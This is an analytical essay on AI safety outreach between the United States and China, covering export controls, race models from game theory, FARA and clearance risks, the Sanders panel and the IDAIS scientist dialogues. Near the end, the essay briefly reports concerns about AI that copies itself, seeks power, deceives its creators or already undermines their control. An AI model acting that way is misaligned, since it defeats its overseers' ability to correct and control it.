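*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, sets out the answer given by supporters of both policies. If AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can obey them only if China slows down too, and chip controls are a way of making sure it does. Anthropic, which supports engaging Chinese experts on safety, has also argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help those efforts. These positions are consistent, but they also confirm what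 the Global Times told its readers, that the people asking for caution want China to stay behind.

Anthropic's representative Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the US. By then Anthropic had barred users in China and majority-Chinese-owned firms anywhere. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and start an arms race.

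Export controls could still be the right policy. Their supporters believe that an authoritarian government with the best AI would be a disaster, and distrust in Beijing may be worth accepting to prevent that. But the controls also harm diplomacy and may not work for long. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that they can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose threatening trade restrictions to win a deal that binds both countries.

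Washington has kept tightening its export controls during its talks with Beijing. In November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group.

Who does the outreach matters a great deal. A visitor from a charity that shares donors and friends with Anthropic can plausibly be accused of wanting to keep chips out of China, while a Chinese professor who calls for safety testing can't. Chinese readers of Huxiu have already learned about such connections. This suspicion hurts effective altruism more than AI safety, because a Chinese laboratory can test its models without any link to the movement, but a local effective altruism group can't easily disown it. Groups that oppose export controls or take no position on them can at least say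 so. If a group supports them, its Chinese colleagues will probably find out, so it would do better to explain its reasons at the start.

### What the gap between the two countries implies

If outreach makes Chinese companies more careful, American companies might become more careful too, or they might simply enjoy a bigger lead. Which is more likely depends partly on how close the race is, and estimates of the gap vary with what they measure.

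| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time by which Chinese models trail American ones | About seven months on average since 2023 (Mahmood, citing Epoch AI) |
| Difference in performance between the best models | 2.7% (Qi, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index) |
| Computing power in the US compared with all that Chinese firms can use | Seven times as much in 2027 if Washington makes deals, 12 times if it enforces strict controls (Rhodium Group) |
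| Huawei's total computing capacity compared with Nvidia's | 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 (an analysis that Anthropic cites) |

The first two figures can both be right, because two models may get similar scores on a test even if one came out months earlier. The last two also measure different things. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the share for Huawei, which is only one Chinese chipmaker, while Rhodium Group counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Rhodium estimates that the United States will have three to 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast China's own chip production will grow.

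China's AI models are close behind America's, but China has far less computing power. As long as that lasts, the first AI system that nobody can control is more likely to be American than Chinese. Persuading every laboratory in China to be careful would not stop an American one from building such a system. This seriously limits what outreach in China can achieve, and it gives people who could work in either country a good reason to consider working in San Francisco.

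But Chinese models can still do harm even though they are seven months behind. Companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai let anyone download their strongest models, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. If such a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testing it before release matters a lot, even if an American model had the same ability half a year earlier.

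Tests also slow development very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares a guess of $25 million for safety evaluations with a likely cost of $25 billion to $75 billion for training OpenAI's GPT-6. At the lower figure, testing adds a thousandth to the cost. For a Chinese company that spent $500 million on a model, the same $25 million of tests would add 5%. Even that is unlikely to change who leads, and a company could start with cheaper tests. By contrast, a six-month pause in China with no American pause would nearly double the seven-month gap.

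Little so far suggests that Americans would relax if China became more careful. Their existing lead hasn't made the White House cautious. When Trump played down calls to slow AI in September, he said that the United States was ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Visible Chinese caution would weaken the objection that China won't slow down. Politicians determined to win no matter what would ignore it, but undecided companies and officials might take it seriously.

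### When trust can change behaviour

A simple game shows when it helps to persuade each side that the other will be careful. Two countries each decide whether to be careful with AI or to race. Each gets 4 points if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the careful country gets 0.

| | The other country is careful | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country is careful | 4 | 0 |
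| Your country races | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country would rather be careful if the other is, but being careful alone is the worst result. If the other country is careful with probability p, being careful gives 4p points on average, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least two thirds.

A government that thinks there is a 60% chance of the other side being careful will race, even though both would prefer a careful world. If meetings and inspections raise its estimate to 70%, above the two-thirds threshold, it will be careful. Raising the estimate from 30% to 40% would not change its decision. In this game, the most useful outreach gives officials on both sides good evidence about what the other is doing. Published safety tests would help, as would the verification research that Bucknall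 and colleagues favour. A popular book in Chinese would do little to raise an American official's estimate. That estimate seems unlikely to reach two thirds while Chinese developers publish safety results for so few of their models.

The result changes if racing against a careful rival is worth 5 points instead of 3. Racing then gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from being careful. Even a government that is certain the other side will be careful gets 5 by racing and only 4 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone can't solve it. The two governments would need an agreement with penalties large enough to remove the gain from cheating.

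Whether the real number is closer to 3 or 5 is one of the main disagreements about AI policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of people who want to race, and rejects it. It argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, if the winner gains a large enough advantage, competitors race no matter how bad a catastrophe that hits them all would be.

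The points in the game help to explain this gloomy result, and also suggest a way out. Start with the version where racing alone pays 5. Now suppose both governments learn that any race, by either side, carries a danger that costs each of them 2 points. Subtract 2 from every result except the one where both are careful:

| | The other country is careful | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country is careful | 4 | −2 |
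| Your country races | 3 | 0 |

A government that is sure its rival will race should still race, because it faces the danger either way and a payoff of 0 is better than −2. But a government that thinks its rival may be careful is back in an assurance game, with the same threshold of two thirds. Convincing both governments of the danger makes trust useful again, but each still needs to trust the other enough to be careful.

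This supports outreach that explains loss of control to the people who advise governments, provided someone also works on building trust. It counts against any message about the glory of winning the race, since that raises the reward for racing. The work also has to happen in both China and the United States. If only China believes in the danger, the United States still gains by racing, and a sensible Chinese government would know that.

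### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of the race goes further by letting each side choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five ingredients:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
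- Safety (s) runs from 0, for no precautions at all, to 1, for complete safety.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is n.
- The maximum, μ, also measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When it is high, a team can't gain much by cutting precautions.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e. Otherwise there is a disaster and everybody gets 0.

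Armstrong and colleagues then work out how much safety each team chooses when nobody can do better by changing its own choice. They do this for three situations: no team knows any capabilities, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas, with μ set at 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
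|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in this table so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, knowledge makes it more dangerous. A team that knows nobody's strength, including its own, takes a moderate view of its chances. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks because that is their only hope of winning. When every team also knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay in front.

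In that last situation, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.4, the chance rises to 60%.

When skill matters little and enmity is fairly low, however, it can be safer for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each team to know only its own. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and μ at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 67% if everyone knows all the capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own. It is still lowest, at 50%, if no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.

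Judging by the model, what people talk about matters more than whether they talk. Researchers from the two countries can safely discuss why AI models deceive people or what a careful developer should do. They should be much more reluctant to reveal how strong an unreleased AI model is, since that moves the race towards the situation where everyone knows everything. Discussing the strength of public AI models has little effect, because outside testers already measure the gap. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

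Joint dual-use research can make the race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's lead, but safer by reducing enmity, or how much each side hates losing. Suppose the lead is 0.6, enmity is 1, and a joint project accidentally cuts the lead to 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. But if working together also halves the enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. Export controls work in reverse, making the race safer by extending the American lead but more dangerous if they increase enmity.

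This also helps with a disagreement about how close the race should be. Anthropic wants a long American lead, and in the model a longer lead makes the leader safer. But the Institute for Law & AI has published a commentary arguing that the closer two rivals are, the more sense it makes for them to declare a truce and keep the balance of power. Both can be right, because a close race is the most dangerous kind if there is no agreement, which is also why both sides would gain most from making one.

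Chinese caution could reduce the risk of disaster as well as help the United States, according to a small extension that isn't in the original model. Suppose enmity is 1, the American lead is 0.4, and China credibly promises never to let its safety fall below 0.3. China can then no longer overtake the United States by dropping all precautions, so the United States can choose a safety level of 0.7 and still win. That would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 30%. But the Americans would have to believe the promise and use the extra room for safety, when they could instead keep their safety at 0.4 and win by more.

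The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses only once, so it can't respond to what the others do. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also assumes that a disaster affects all teams equally. A government that thinks an accident in California would mostly hurt Californians has less reason to care about American precautions, and less reason to make promises that allow them. Chinese and American scientists can therefore do some of the most useful outreach in this model by explaining to their own officials why the damage would cross borders, which doesn't require them to share code with each other.

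## How contact with China is received in the United States

American scientists can explain the risk of losing control of AI to their own officials only if those officials trust them, and contact with China can damage that trust. People who organise outreach in China often want to influence policy in Washington too. Because American developers are still ahead, a project that persuades one laboratory in Beijing could leave the world less safe if Congress stops listening to its organisers as a result.

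### Security clearances and suspicion of researchers

The US government's standard security questionnaire asks applicants to list foreigners with whom they have had close or continuing contact in the previous seven years. It also asks about foreign travel and dealings with foreign officials. Investigators consider how close each tie is, which country it involves and whether somebody could use it to pressure the applicant, so having a friend in Beijing is not automatically disqualifying. But a person who took 80,000 Hours' advice in 2018 and spent three years in China will have a lot more to explain than one who stayed in Washington. This matters to anyone considering such a move who may later want a job that requires a clearance.

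Researchers of Chinese origin can come under suspicion without doing any outreach. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for hiding Chinese ties. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Although the programme has ended, Chinese American scientists still have good reason to keep it in mind when a charity asks them to help with a workshop in Shanghai.

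### What an entity listing forbids

The Commerce Department's Entity List places restrictions on foreign organisations that the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The department added Z.ai in January 2025, although the company had signed the Seoul safety commitments. It added the Beijing Academy of AI that March. SenseTime and iFlytek, two older Chinese AI developers, have been on the list since 2019.

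Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technical knowledge covered by American export rules needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. The rules cover even ordinary American laptops. They also cover unpublished know-how, so an engineer can break them by explaining a secret training method in conversation.

A listing is much narrower than Treasury sanctions, which freeze assets and ban most dealings. It doesn't stop Americans from meeting or debating the academy's staff, and the export rules don't cover published research.

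| Contact with a listed laboratory | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Speaking at its conference about published work | No |
| Writing a joint paper | Usually not, if the authors share only research they mean to publish |
| Sending it an unreleased set of model tests | Probably |
| Giving it American chips or computers | Yes |

People often limit contact with China more than the law requires. A university lawyer who isn't sure about a joint paper can say no, and a congressional aide who sees a listed institution beside an American's name may not ask what the listing covers.

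### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a discussion at the Capitol on AI as an existential threat. It was streamed live online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, who joined by video from China. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance.

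All four said that prominent warnings about human extinction were not exaggerated. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, and he stood by an earlier call to stop developing it. He doubted anyone could ever prove an AI system completely safe. His institute had sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for each, so he called AI "a mirror" of human behaviour. But he disagreed with Krueger's bleak view of the future, hoped people could one day build a "super altruistic" AI, and said he was not against powerful AI as such.

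Xue thought international efforts to govern AI were fragmented, partly because of geopolitics and partly because technology moves faster than rules. When Sanders asked about Chinese regulation, Xue described a mixture of general laws, quick rules for new products and voluntary promises by companies, and admitted to "weaknesses and problems here and there". Xue also called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative", and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could cooperate on safety despite their rivalry. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists shared monitoring of risks and mutual recognition of standards among the possible subjects for cooperation.

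Sanders's meeting of US and Chinese scientists on AI drew criticism before anyone had spoken. That afternoon, Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had objected to the inclusion of scientists from China. Bessent wrote on social media that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Fox News said Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a Washington Post editorial called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, as Pekingnology recounts.

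Sanders pointed out to reporters that Donald Trump was about to visit Xi Jinping, and said that if the two presidents could meet, so could leading scientists. He added that competition with China didn't rule out cooperation to keep AI safe.

That is a good answer to people who think the scientists shouldn't talk at all, but it doesn't address the more reasonable worry that Chinese speakers with official posts can't criticise their government as freely as Americans can. Tegmark told the audience that his country regulated AI less than sandwiches, and Xue was never likely to say anything like that about China.

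Tegmark was also trying to hold together an unusual alliance, which he jokingly called a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" after Sanders and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that courts conservatives, told Axios that the United States must talk to China "from a position of strength" and called the Communist Party an adversary. Safety groups that need Republican votes have a clear reason to talk about China as Steinhauser does, which would be harder for an organisation known for friendly meetings in Beijing.

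### What the critics documented

Nineteen days after the panel, the Bitcoin Policy Institute published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), by its head of research, Sam Lyman. The report presents the panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The institute is an interested party, since it lobbies for American leadership in computing infrastructure and Sanders had introduced a bill to halt new AI data centres a month before the panel. Lyman used to be Bessent's chief speechwriter, and before that he worked on public policy for Riot Platforms, a digital-assets and AI infrastructure company.

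Some of what Lyman describes is easy to check, because Chinese state media criticised American data centres under their own names. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed the data centres for rising energy prices, and China Daily ran a similar article the following March. Meanwhile, according to Lyman, the Chinese state was paying up to half the energy costs of some of its own AI data centres. An American reader can fairly conclude that these outlets want to slow down American AI.

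There is also substantial evidence that Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing non-profits, has financed groups that closely follow Chinese government positions. The New York Times traced his money to a network of these groups in 2023. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. One group with money from the network, the anti-war organisation CodePink, criticised American data centres in January 2026, calling them part of a "new Cold War on China".

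It is less certain who ultimately provides the money. Lyman quotes a charge sheet in which the Delhi police named the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster" in a related Indian case, but in his conclusion he describes this police accusation as something "judicially identified". He does accept that investigators have yet to establish whether the state media, Singham's network and other foreign donors formally coordinate. Those other donors are mainly Swiss and British, and fund environmental and progressive causes.

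OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) added evidence of covert activity that June. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. The people behind one group posed as Americans and complained on social media that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The other group posted cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category on a scale of how far such campaigns spread.

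OpenAI also has an interest here, because it needs data centres, but it was well placed to see what the people using its accounts had asked for. They asked for comic strips about electricity prices, which would have been an odd way for Beijing's operatives to spread fear of superintelligence. OpenAI doesn't connect these users with any safety scientist.

### What they inferred about the scientists

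The case against Zeng and Xue is much weaker. Lyman writes that they had spent years "executing Chinese state media's English-language playbook". As evidence, he cites Zeng's opinion articles in China Daily and Global Times and Xue's appearances in those papers and on CGTN. Xue is also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. American audiences should know about such positions because they limit what a speaker can say.

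But the state or the Party owns all of China's main English-language media, so an academic who wants to reach foreigners through Chinese media has little choice but to use those outlets. The articles are evidence of what Zeng and Xue were willing to say in public, but they don't show that anyone told either of them what to say in the Senate.

Lyman also says that Xue criticised American chip controls on CGTN in February 2025 and repeated the argument on the Senate platform two months later. The panel actually took place 14 months after the interview, and Xue's remarks in the transcript don't mention chip controls. Neither Chinese speaker mentioned data centres. Zeng did want to stop the development of superintelligence, but that would restrict Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.

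These distinctions mostly disappeared as the accusations spread. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to obstruct data centres, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign* (2026). Jason Smith, chair of the House tax committee, said he had traced Chinese money to non-profits that organise protests against data centres, and wanted the Treasury to end their tax exemptions. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* notes that many such claims relied on the institute's report.

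On 21 July, six Republican House members wrote to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, citing the Bitcoin Policy Institute, OpenAI and Fox News (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They asked the Justice Department to find out whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents, and whether non-profits are hiding foreign influence. They didn't mention the Sanders panel, Zeng, Xue or existential risk, but their wording is broad enough to include the many AI safety groups that campaign on export controls, usually to keep or tighten them.

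Some people who want more data centres think this approach is foolish. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, wrote that pretending "AI anxiety is fake" was the surest way to fail. About seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre built near them, according to a Gallup poll cited by NOTUS. The poll also suggests that the damage from contact with China is mostly among politicians and officials. Most voters are worried about more immediate things, such as their electricity bills.

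### When someone has to register as a foreign agent

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda. It doesn't ban lobbying for foreigners, but the people who do it must register and disclose whom they work for and what they do. A person generally has to register if all of these are true:

- They act for a "foreign principal". This can be a foreign government, but also a company, university, foundation or private individual abroad.
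- They act at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. This also covers working for an intermediary that the principal controls or mostly pays for.
- They do certain kinds of work for the principal inside the United States, such as trying to change public policy, handling its publicity, raising money or speaking for it to American officials.
- No exemption applies. There is one for academic and scientific work, but it doesn't cover attempts to influence policy.

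Agreeing with a foreign government does not by itself make someone a foreign agent under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that a "request" under the act lies somewhere between a command and a plea. An American scientist who returns from Beijing convinced that the two countries should share safety tests, and says so to a senator, is not speaking for anyone else.

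Ordinary outreach therefore doesn't meet the test. An American charity that runs a seminar in Shanghai or advises on a Chinese translation is promoting its own message. The Sanders panel doesn't seem to meet the test either, since an American senator chose the topic and invited the speakers. Nothing public suggests that Tegmark or Krueger spoke at China's request.

The risk begins when Americans promote a Chinese organisation's message in the United States. If Xue's institute asked an American colleague to arrange meetings with Senate staff and promote its plan for "safe zones", the colleague might well have to register, even if unpaid. An American non-profit that lobbied Congress on instructions from a Chinese laboratory would have an even clearer duty to register. The same rule applies to friendly countries, so a foundation in London that directs an American group to lobby for a testing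 law is also a foreign principal.

A person who wilfully breaks the law can get up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the government can also sue to make someone register. A separate criminal law, Section 951, covers agents of foreign governments who fail to notify the attorney general. Cases under it usually involve spying or other secret work, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026).

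The rules for non-profits may become less predictable. Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025) warned that officials had begun to narrow their reading of an exemption that many non-profits rely on. In August 2026 the Justice Department said it planned a final rule to widen exemptions commonly used by companies and law firms, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). A bill in Congress would also make some tax-exempt groups register if they took money from a "foreign country of concern", according to Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. An American safety group might then have to register because of a Chinese grant, whatever the donor had asked it to do.

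### Enforcement up to December 2026

The government's approach has changed direction since early 2025. That February, the Justice Department told prosecutors to save criminal charges for conduct that resembled traditional espionage, according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*. That September, a presidential memorandum renewed scrutiny of foundations and their funding networks. By July 2026, a grand jury in New York was investigating Singham, first over possible FARA violations and then also over taxes, according to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (2026). News reports up to early December don't mention any charges against him.

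In September, Trump began to attack critics of AI directly. On the 14th he wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said made only China happy. In another post he said that people who think AI will destroy the world, or who call data centres bad for their neighbourhood, were revolutionaries for an evil cause. This groups AI safety researchers with local protesters, although many of the researchers have no objection to data centres.

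Two days after the first post, the Justice Department issued a public reminder about FARA and Section 951. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, by the journalist Klippenstein (2026), described the reminder as a threat to anyone whose public activity furthers a foreign power's goals. Wiley read it as a reminder of existing law that might lead to more enforcement. Wiley's reading fits the law better, since a person still has to act as somebody's agent. But the timing gave critics of AI reason to be nervous, and a small charity can't easily afford to be the test case.

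The cases that followed don't look like a campaign against AI safety. In October, prosecutors halted a case against a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted a Russian in November over an alleged plot to spy on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. On 1 December, another grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen on charges of acting as an unregistered agent and lying to federal agents, according to the department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). None of these cases appears to involve AI advocacy, and there is no public record of FARA charges against an AI safety group.

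### Whether official talks protect private contact

Supporters of outreach can now make Sanders's argument more forcefully than he could in April, because the two governments have since set up their standing dialogue on AI. It is hard to call talking to China about AI disloyal while the president is doing the same. American negotiators also need people who know which Chinese scientists work on loss of control and what those scientists mean by it.

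But Trump's posts about traitors came in the same month as the first session of those talks. The administration evidently sees no contradiction in negotiating with China while suspecting private citizens who have contacts there. Unlike a government delegation, which speaks for the United States, a charity has to explain whom it represents and who funds it. So the talks make it more respectable for an American researcher to raise AI risk, but they do much less to protect the researcher from hostile questions about Chinese contacts.

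Outreach on AI safety is more likely to face these questions than outreach on effective altruism. A club in Shanghai that raises money for mosquito nets has no obvious bearing on American AI policy. It could still cause trouble for people elsewhere in the movement if a hostile congressional aide pointed to shared donors to link the club to a group that lobbies on chip policy.

Chinese law requires foreign foundations to have an official partner in China, and a member of Congress may treat that partner as evidence of Communist Party influence. Organisers can at least publish a project's funders, purpose and participating institutions, without naming individual students.

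## What talks between scientists and between governments can do instead

A foundation can bring Chinese and American experts together to discuss AI risk without recruiting anyone in China. It can pay for a few dozen people to meet for a few days, sometimes in a third country, and publish whatever they agree on. Such a meeting is called a track-two dialogue, while talks between governments are called track one. Universities and officials in both countries have dealt with track-two dialogues for years, so they will probably accept one more readily than an effective altruism fellowship.

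### How a track-two dialogue works

Many of these dialogues have a host from each country. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund, run one on the digital economy. At its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record for four days, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They then published an agreed text and a list of the delegates.

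Talking off the record lets a former official try out an idea that a serving one couldn't mention without seeming to offer a concession. Hosts like to invite former officials because people in government still listen to them. The drawback of talking off the record is that outsiders see only the agreed text, so they can't tell who objected to which sentence or what the group dropped to get everyone's signature.

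The best-known series of talks between scientists on AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

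The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped develop the first meeting, and the forum became independent of FAR.AI in late 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from AI companies, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, which doesn't name the donors. The organisers would be wise to name them there, because both governments look closely at foreign money.

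Company staff take part in the talks. The chief executive of Z.ai and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and an Anthropic researcher signed the Venice statement that September. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Toby Ord also signed in Beijing, so the talks have had some contact with effective altruism, but people can sign a statement about dangerous models without accepting the movement's ideas.

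The Beijing meeting shows how a statement reaches officials. On the first day the scientists presented their research, discussed possible regulations and agreed on a statement. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads and discussed existential risk with them. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice the scientists again wrote their statement first, and policy experts, including former heads of state, joined them afterwards, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

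### What the scientists agreed

IDAIS had met five times by the end of 2026.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation to keep frontier AI under control |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
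| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to check them |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, global red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI that is safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Joint work to stop terrorists and criminals using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks |

These are requests rather than commitments, because a professor can't bind a government and a company scientist usually can't bind the company. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes Russell as saying at the first meeting that developers who couldn't show their systems were safe should not build or deploy them, "Full stop", but his statement didn't require any developer to stop.

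The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the 2025 meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, attended along with Yao, Russell, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. The signatories asked for tests and monitoring before and after release, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Afterwards they presented the text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* adds that Hinton privately discussed AI safety with government officials.

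Taken together, the Beijing and Shanghai statements are rather discouraging. In March 2024 the scientists said that no AI should be able to deceive its creators. Sixteen months later they said that some systems were already undermining their creators' control, and they were still asking for somebody to enforce red lines.

The London statement is narrower and more detailed. The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative held the meeting at the Royal Society, and all four original conveners attended. The participants drafted and signed the text over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that people with very limited resources would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted a legal compact, instead of voluntary promises, under which governments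 and developers would agree on danger levels that trigger testing and delay a model's release. They also asked for compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which someone could use to make a virus.

The English and official Chinese versions, both in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), don't quite match. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. More importantly, "non-state actors" are defined in English as non-governmental groups that intend to misuse AI and are able to, but in Chinese as people acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking company that works for a government could therefore count in English but not in Chinese. Officials who distrust each other should check their translations very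 carefully, since even scientists who agree can publish two definitions of the main threat.

### Whether the wording reached policy

The closest match is between the Beijing statement of March 2024 and China's first national AI safety framework, published six months later. The scientists had warned about AI that copies itself and seeks power, and the framework describes a future AI that does both. Xue Lan, a senior government adviser who signed the statement, could plausibly have passed its ideas on to the drafters. But AI safety researchers had written about both risks for years, so the drafters may have found the ideas elsewhere.

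Ya-Qin Zhang said at the time of the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. Zhang was in a good position to know but, as one of the founders, also had a reason to view the series favorably.

A later match is weaker evidence that the scientists' talks influenced Chinese policy. The Venice scientists discussed early warning thresholds and asked for emergency agreements. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, in a speech that MIRI quotes. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) asked for nearly the same thing. But Chinese officials have long used those words for floods and epidemics, and could easily have applied them to AI without any influence from Venice.

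Less than four weeks after the London meeting, the American and Chinese governments were discussing how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The London statement therefore appeared to have the fastest effect, but the governments would probably have discussed the subject anyway. Anthropic had released its Mythos model that April, and according to Chow, the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed both governments.

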